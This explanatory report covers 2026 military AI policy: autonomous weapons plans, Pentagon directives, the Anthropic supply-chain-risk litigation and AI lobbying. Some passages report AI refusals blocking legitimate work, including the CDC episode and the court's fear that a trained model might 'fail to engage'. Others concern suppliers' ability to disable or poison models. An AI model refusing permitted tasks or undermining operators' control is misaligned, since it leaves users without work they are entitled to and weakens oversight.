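Simmons-Edler and colleagues report, citing Elsa Kania and other analysts, that China and Russia have both set 2028–2030 as the start of major automation of their armed forces. China wants to upgrade its Wing Loong drones so that they depend less on remote operators. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", which draws civilian research into military work, major universities have joined AI weapons programmes. China plans to modernise over decades, while Russia has already used partly autonomous weapons, including the Lancet and the V2U, in an existing war.

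These plans show that both countries want more autonomy, but not how much human control they would give up. The Chinese announcement called for what translators usually render as "intelligence", which could include planning and logistics as well as decisions to fire. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also rely on secondary analyses, and their account describes the situation in 2024, when they expected the United States to begin deployment before either rival. A Chinese planner could therefore have used the American programme to justify China's own, as the security dilemma predicts.

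### Existing law and the chain of command

The Pentagon bases its case that existing law suffices on rules that apply to every weapon. According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm. If a machine could meet those standards better than a frightened soldier, banning it might lead to more civilian deaths.

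The law needs a person to hold responsible. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how a commander would be responsible if a swarm hunting scattered tanks broke the law. Outsiders also cannot easily check that the Pentagon follows its own procedures. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch adds that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in armed drone operations. The directive is some evidence that the general law needs more detailed rules, although the Pentagon could reply that it can write them without a treaty, as it has already done.

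Officials object even more strongly to limits set by suppliers. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 promised an "AI-first" fighting force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that on 9 January the department adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. US law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts this term could not rule them out by contract. The June memorandum went further, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify a military AI system. It also required them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of at most a year.

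The case for this policy is partly practical and partly democratic. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that the model will not stop working partway through. If a private supplier can switch it off, the supplier gains a veto over decisions for which an elected government is accountable, even though voters cannot remove the supplier's chief executive.

None of this is an argument against limits set by Congress, because a statute can forbid a use without giving any company the power to disable its model. Refusing to sell a model for some uses is also different from disabling it during a battle. And developers may know best where their models fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic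 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The report adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside such weapons.

The administration accepts some built-in limits. Its memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It therefore wants systems that people can stop, as long as the government controls when they are stopped.

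### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the original version did not ban autonomous weapons, but anyone in the department who wanted to develop one had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

The 2023 version kept this approach. Senior officials review a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The weapon must undergo realistic testing, and the directive aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group. Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that these changes made the process easier to follow without imposing major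 new limits. Just Security interprets the current policy as not authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has never directly stated that it does not deploy them.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive by about 3 September. No public report had confirmed a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive never had a fixed revision cycle before. The new annual reviews will also give officials regular opportunities to loosen the rules.

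A related memo on counter-drone systems, which Hegseth signed in September, shows how the department now views caution. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days after reviewers receive the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The order covers defensive equipment and leaves the rules for its operational use unchanged. The principle is sensible when drones are attacking a base, because delay can be deadly, but it would be harder to justify for an offensive weapon that hunts people.

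### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. He said it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a military service such as the Army. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the lesson he drew from the war in Ukraine was to build a system that can adapt quickly, not that any one type of drone wins wars. A rule requiring people to choose targets would not prevent the Pentagon from redesigning and buying drones faster, so much of what Hegseth wants is compatible with human control.

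Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, set most of its deadlines in a memo of 30 November. Project Meridian, a separate study of future warfare, has its own deadlines.

| Deadline | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's special powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
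| 28 January 2027 | Deliver the Project Meridian report |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Accounts differ on how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create the command under existing law, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. Under the November memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress can therefore limit the command's powers more easily than it can stop the project.

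Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise a similar organisation, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line but narrower purchasing powers. When the National Law Review published its analysis, the provision appeared only in the Senate's version.

### Budgets, careers and contractors

Institutions may also oppose limits because they would lose money or influence. Project Agincourt's staff can recommend how the armed forces divide their investment and where to move resources. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will create its own component of the new command. The Army has ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and new autonomous units across aviation, armour and other branches. Once promotions and budgets depend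 on autonomous weapons, officers will have reasons to defend those weapons even if the military case for them weakens.

Project Meridian gives the industry a more direct role. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, leads its commissioning. Its co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House. MeriTalk reports that they will map the future of warfare, identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions. Anduril, which Luckey co-founded, sells autonomous weapons and could fill some of the gaps he helps to identify. His experience may make his advice more useful, but he has a financial interest in the project's findings.

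The Pentagon's plans for buying equipment show the same closeness. In October, the leaders of Project Agincourt described a system that would connect robotics companies directly with military units. They promised that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which products expand or disappear, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Honest tests would partly protect against contractors who oversell. But a test of how well a weapon finds its targets would reward autonomy, and the Pentagon would also have to measure mistaken attacks and loss of control.

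An institution with an interest in an argument can still be right. Zaluzhnyi had no stake in the American command when he wrote about jamming, and he drew his point from a war his country was fighting. Claims that only insiders can check, such as how reliable a new weapon is or how large a lead a rival has, most need independent evidence.

### Military reasons for caution

Some people within the defence establishment also urge caution, but they usually don't ask for binding limits. The targeting doctrine that foresees fully autonomous systems also describes reliance on AI alone as a source of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whichever tool they use. The doctrine therefore supports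 more human control than the speed argument alone would suggest, but leaves the rules to other documents.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) made the military case more forcefully in a letter about the revision of Directive 3000.09. He warned that hastily fielded weapons could attack American troops, and that enemies might trigger such incidents by manipulating the software. An incident could also lead a host country to restrict US access to its bases or airspace. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse these risks. On this account, the United States could lose military advantage by moving too fast, because its forces need allies' bases to fight far from home.

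The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six said their teams had found risks in using the system in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

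Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, some were at an early stage, and finding a risk may be a sign of good testing. The staffing shortage is harder to excuse. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire 10 people in 2023, but by February 2026 had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. That arrangement requires enough qualified people inside the department to do the checking.

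### The political cost of war

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that even perfectly reliable autonomous weapons could make the world more dangerous. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They worry that a government which sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so voters have less reason to oppose the war. A strong state could then attack a weak one with little opposition at home. Leaders of equally strong states might accept more small clashes with each other, any of which could grow into a larger war.

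Better software would not solve this problem, and might make it worse by replacing more soldiers. Keeping a human in the loop would not solve it either, because a remote operator is also far from danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that weaker states will turn to terrorism or assassination if they cannot kill an invader's soldiers. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian leaders would also find it harder to discover war crimes. The paper therefore recommends a significant human presence in combat, public reports on how armed forces use these weapons, and independent observers in their command centres.

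Defence ministries have a strong reply, because it is hard to ask a government to risk its soldiers' lives so that its voters will dislike war more, especially when the country is defending itself. Drones may also help a small state resist a larger one while losing fewer people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that weapons that save lives in each war can still increase total deaths if wars become more common. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in an average war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half. The paper uses historical parallels to support its prediction of more frequent wars, but it does not measure how much autonomous weapons increase the likelihood of war.

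Its second warning, about civilian research, is that governments may restrict exports, censor publications and monitor researchers if they come to regard AI experts, data and computer chips as military resources. The June 2026 memorandum is a small step in that direction, since it seeks partnerships with willing companies that may include help with vetting their staff. It does not order any censorship of research.

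Simmons-Edler and colleagues would regulate weapons research and military datasets but leave basic AI research alone. They consider it futile to try to stop autonomous weapons from spreading by restricting hardware or software. Someone who accepts their case for limits on autonomous weapons could therefore still oppose limits on developing general AI.

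## What happened when Anthropic limited military use of its model?

In 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use the Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. A federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation.

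### The contract and its two exceptions

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to spread AI across the department.

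Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These were purely use restrictions. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

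Anthropic also limits Claude by training it to follow certain values. On the commercial version, a separate monitoring system can intervene when it detects harmful activity, but on Claude Gov the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The company's dispute with the Pentagon began over the contract, but the Washington court later gave great weight to what Anthropic could train into a model.

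### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a condition it made general policy in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months.

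Amodei had different reasons for the two refusals. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. In a public statement on 26 February, he described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Better models could remove that objection, but not his objection to surveillance, which concerned the law. In Anthropic's view, AI allowed far more intrusive monitoring of Americans than lawmakers anticipated when they wrote the current rules. For instance, agencies can lawfully collect many scattered records about a person, and AI could cheaply combine them into a detailed profile without breaking a promise to stay within the law.

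NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It objected to a supplier forbidding something the law allows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Three days later, he publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

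If the Pentagon did not want the two uses, it would have given up little at the time by agreeing to exclude them. Its better argument is that plans change, and that somebody has to interpret words such as "mass surveillance" during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. He described this as an "approval role" in military decisions.

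Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, saw the same proposal as an offer to relax the policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Both descriptions are fair, because the offer would have given the military more freedom than a flat prohibition, but an officer with only minutes to act would still have had to reach Anthropic by phone first.

Distrust also grew after an Anthropic executive asked another military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

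### The February deadline

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later considered these threats inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential. A Pentagon official could argue that a supplier's terms matter because it can be both dangerous and essential, but a government that feared deliberate sabotage would have little reason to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it.

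Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He wrote that the company had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the department into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from buying Claude for its accounts department. The government's lawyers later conceded that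 no statute authorised such a ban.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close", but they did not reach a deal. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute.

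In the autumn, the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It had also removed them from the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by the contractor Palantir.

### Two laws and two courts

The case split between two courts because Hegseth used two laws on the same day. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, one designation relied on a fairly narrow statute that protects the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers federal purchasing generally. Anthropic could challenge the first in an ordinary trial court, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth posted online. It had to take any challenge to the second directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

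| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Other measures in dispute | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks all the measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
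| Later steps | The government appealed against the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Anthropic and the government both treated the designations as legally separate. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that the two statutes were different sources of authority. After Lin's August ruling, the government told the same court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). So each court could reach its own result without formally overruling the other.

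### The California ruling

Lin's March injunction only restored the position before 27 February, when the Pentagon could still have changed suppliers by ordinary means, so it did not oblige the department to keep using Claude. In August she again accepted that the department could choose its vendors freely, but ruled that it could not use a national-security label to punish one for speaking out.

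Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Hegseth had already announced it. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The usage policy had not troubled the department before, and officials mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. Lin concluded that the measures violated the First Amendment because Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for them. She also found that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting, since it had shown no emergency.

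Lin's reading of the statute matters more for AI policy. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, such as planting malicious code. But Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and she did not think a supplier became a potential enemy by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly.

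The government's technical case also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. By then, Anthropic had explained that a deployed Claude model is static, that the company cannot access it, and that an "update" means replacing it with a newly trained model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. The government produced nothing to rebut this and warned instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could do the same, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic.

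The Pentagon also lost on procedural grounds. The law requires the secretary to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters discussed none. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract. The government lost on most points, but Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favour of agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

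Joel Thayer (2026) criticised the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepted that courts should review national-security claims, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. His argument does not depend on Anthropic having hostile intent, and the judges in Washington soon adopted a similar one.

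### The Washington ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

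On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. MeriTalk summarises two pieces of evidence behind their decision. Restrictions that Anthropic had encoded in Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

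The danger he described is plausible. If Anthropic trained a model to refuse to help an autonomous weapon attack people, the model might also refuse a similar-looking request from an air-defence system, even though a person had approved the shot. This could harm the crew even if the designers had not intended it. According to Military Times, Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly.

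The judges saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report. But they held that the existence of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, and had given it prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision.

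Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed FASCSA to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic had openly built safety restrictions into its products. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

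The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November, after Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. The company could also ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

### Why the courts disagreed

The rulings differed partly for legal reasons. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the statute it was applying did not require a bad motive. Lin also had to judge the orders by Trump and Hegseth, which contained most of the insults and went far beyond military systems. The FASCSA designation was narrower and left other federal agencies free to use Claude.

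The law does not explain everything. Both designations arose from the same dispute and had the same date. Lin decided that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it in public, while the Washington majority decided that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a term. Officials may well have had both reasons. A court then has to ask what they would have done if the company had refused in private, and the two courts evidently viewed that question differently.

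Lin focused on the model already in use, which Anthropic could not change, while Katsas was concerned with how the company might train Claude and therefore what a model might refuse to do. Refusals met by government users partly support his concern, but the California record makes one known example less worrying. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that a built-in limit can obstruct legitimate work, but it is weaker evidence about a military version that the Pentagon tests before use.

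Testing cannot eliminate the risk, because nobody can try every request that a war might produce. But this is true of every developer's models, including models from developers that have agreed to all lawful uses. The Pentagon could have dealt with an unsuitable model by not buying it. Its lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not raised this problem and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The evidence therefore supports the Pentagon's wish to choose another model more strongly than it supports the label.

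The government's conduct after March further weakens the case for the label. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. Agencies that believed Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models would have been very unlikely to use one to protect sensitive networks.

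Government lawyers also described the § 3252 designation as narrower than Hegseth had. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing, reports that they gave assurances that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under that designation, a contractor could also use Claude to write software for a national-security system, unless the department separately told the contractor not to.

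### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic's model. GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT, and in January Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join them. The department's "any lawful use" policy also applied to these models, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

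OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly lacked the constraints that Anthropic had wanted, but OpenAI and the Pentagon described a "safety layer" around the model. Amodei dismissed this layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that was later leaked to the press. He was writing about a direct competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so his judgement is not independent evidence.

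Under such a contract, autonomous weapons are limited only by the law of war, American statutes and the Pentagon's own directive. The practical difference from Anthropic's terms is that the Pentagon can revise its directive without asking Google, OpenAI or xAI, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's consent to change the usage policy.

If a technical safeguard such as OpenAI's layer never blocks a lawful request, it adds little to what the law already requires. If it does block some, the Pentagon could have the same worry about it that Katsas had about Claude. OpenAI may have avoided a conflict because the Pentagon trusts the company to resolve such cases in the military's favour, or because no such case has come up.

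Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Thayer filed one supporting the Pentagon. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. That fear gives other developers a commercial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, whatever they think of autonomous weapons.

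### Limits in contracts and limits in models

The Washington ruling makes it riskier for a developer to combine contractual limits with trained refusals. A contract clause alone leaves the military able to do what it has promised not to do. Once the developer can also train the model to refuse, the Pentagon may treat the clause as a warning about how the next model will behave. A company that wants military business could respond by training a separate version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic had partly done with Claude Gov. It could also say less about the limits it builds in, which would leave commanders worse informed. Henderson's distinction between open restrictions and secret sabotage would at least give companies a reason to be honest.

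Katsas's reasoning applies to limits that make a model decline an order, not to limits that make it accept shutdown, so the case is poor evidence that armed forces always oppose built-in limits.

The episode also provides little evidence of how much Anthropic's two exceptions hindered the military. The exceptions had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Anthropic's government customers had praised the model's performance. Hegseth credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities". But since the Pentagon said it had no plans for either excluded use, this record cannot show how much the exceptions would hinder a force that did want fully autonomous weapons. Replacing Claude certainly took the Pentagon some effort, since it allowed itself six months for the change.

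The exceptions were also narrower than the public argument suggested. In June 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that Amnesty International says killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that this use would not have crossed the company's red lines. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows people to use a model to help choose targets, and a company that cannot see its customer's prompts may never learn how the customer used its model.

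Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of the two uses, but the Pentagon could still turn to other developers for them. A state that restrains itself alone faces a similar problem. Under a law that prohibited either use for every supplier, no company could gain business by accepting what another had refused. Neither court had to rule on such a law.

Neither court considered limits on AGI. Anthropic was restricting what one customer could do with its existing models while it continued to build more capable ones, and its main argument about weapons was that the models were not yet good enough. Whether a developer accepted every demand the Pentagon made in 2026 or refused to arm drones, it could still support or oppose a legal limit on training more powerful systems.

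## Why do AI developers oppose limits, and why do some ask for them?

A development limit would restrict AI developers themselves, unlike the terms Anthropic set for the Pentagon. Their business is selling stronger models, so they have a commercial reason to resist a limit. Yet in September 2026 the heads of several leading developers said publicly that the industry should slow down.

### Money, delay and vague rules

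Developers raise money on the promise of models far more capable than today's. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that it was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Only AI that did a large part of the world's paid work could earn sums like that, so a law that stopped development short of AGI would lower what investors would pay for the company.

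Developers also fear being overtaken. A company that delays a release for testing may lose customers to one that does not, and in Gan's model a company that rushes bears only part of the risk it creates. Quartz reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic acknowledged this pressure in a January essay, calling the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", though Quartz considered the essay partly a positioning statement.

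In public, opponents of limits talk more about how delay would harm everyone else. Amodei makes this case better than many of them, though he now wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people will die because of a slowdown. But he sells the technology, and his forecast assumes that rapid development does not cause a disaster first.

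Opponents also often complain that rules are vague, with some justification. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants strict regulation but admits that he does not know how to specify a risk report that a determined developer could not game. He adds that Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy a Californian law, alongside the policy it actually follows. A loosely worded duty could heavily burden an honest company while barely affecting a cynical one.

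### How the China argument works

The best-funded opponent of strict rules is Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president and by venture capitalists. It supports regulation through one national framework, which would spare developers a different law in each state. The group's strategists said in Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) that this framework must ensure that the United States "wins the race against China". A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times for *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) that the group supports consumer protection "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers".

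This framing turns a dispute about a company's duties into one about national defeat, and makes a legislator who votes for those duties seem to be voting for China. Neither statement includes an estimate of how long any particular rule would delay a developer. A duty to publish test results might take a developer weeks to meet, while a ban on training would stop its progress altogether. The argument is much stronger against the ban, but lobbyists can use it against both.

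Anthropic has cited Chinese AI development when asking for more rules. After a congressional hearing in June 2025, Anthropic (2025) told a House committee in writing that R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. Anthropic had tested R1 and found it competitive with American models in mathematics but weaker in other respects. DeepSeek had reported training the underlying model on Nvidia chips, which Anthropic thought it had probably obtained before the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. At the hearing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) said that tests of DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's own showed why developers should be transparent about dangerous capabilities.

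In a later paper on American leadership, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped it from evading chip controls and from "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company competes with the developers it wants to restrain.

A longer lead also strengthens the case for caution, because a clear leader can delay somewhat and still be ahead. Zvi reports that Amodei now argues roughly this. Someone who says that America is far ahead but cannot spare a few months for testing therefore needs a further reason, such as a belief that China would catch up very fast.

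### Two networks and one election

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which supported allies in both parties and spent heavily against politicians who wanted strict rules. Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that by the end of 2025 it had received $50.3 million and spent $11 million, leaving $39.3 million.

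The network claimed to have raised a much larger sum in the same period, $125 million (NOTUS, 2026), but that total included affiliated groups and, according to Fox News, consisted of commitments. The main committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Of that, $75 million came from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Official filings do not cover all of the network's funding, because the network includes Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed.

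A rival network, Public First, supports stricter oversight. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million himself and that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because using Anthropic's money for other costs frees other donors' money for campaigns. Meta concentrated on state politics and announced $65 million for two committees of its own.

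NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the totals after the November elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
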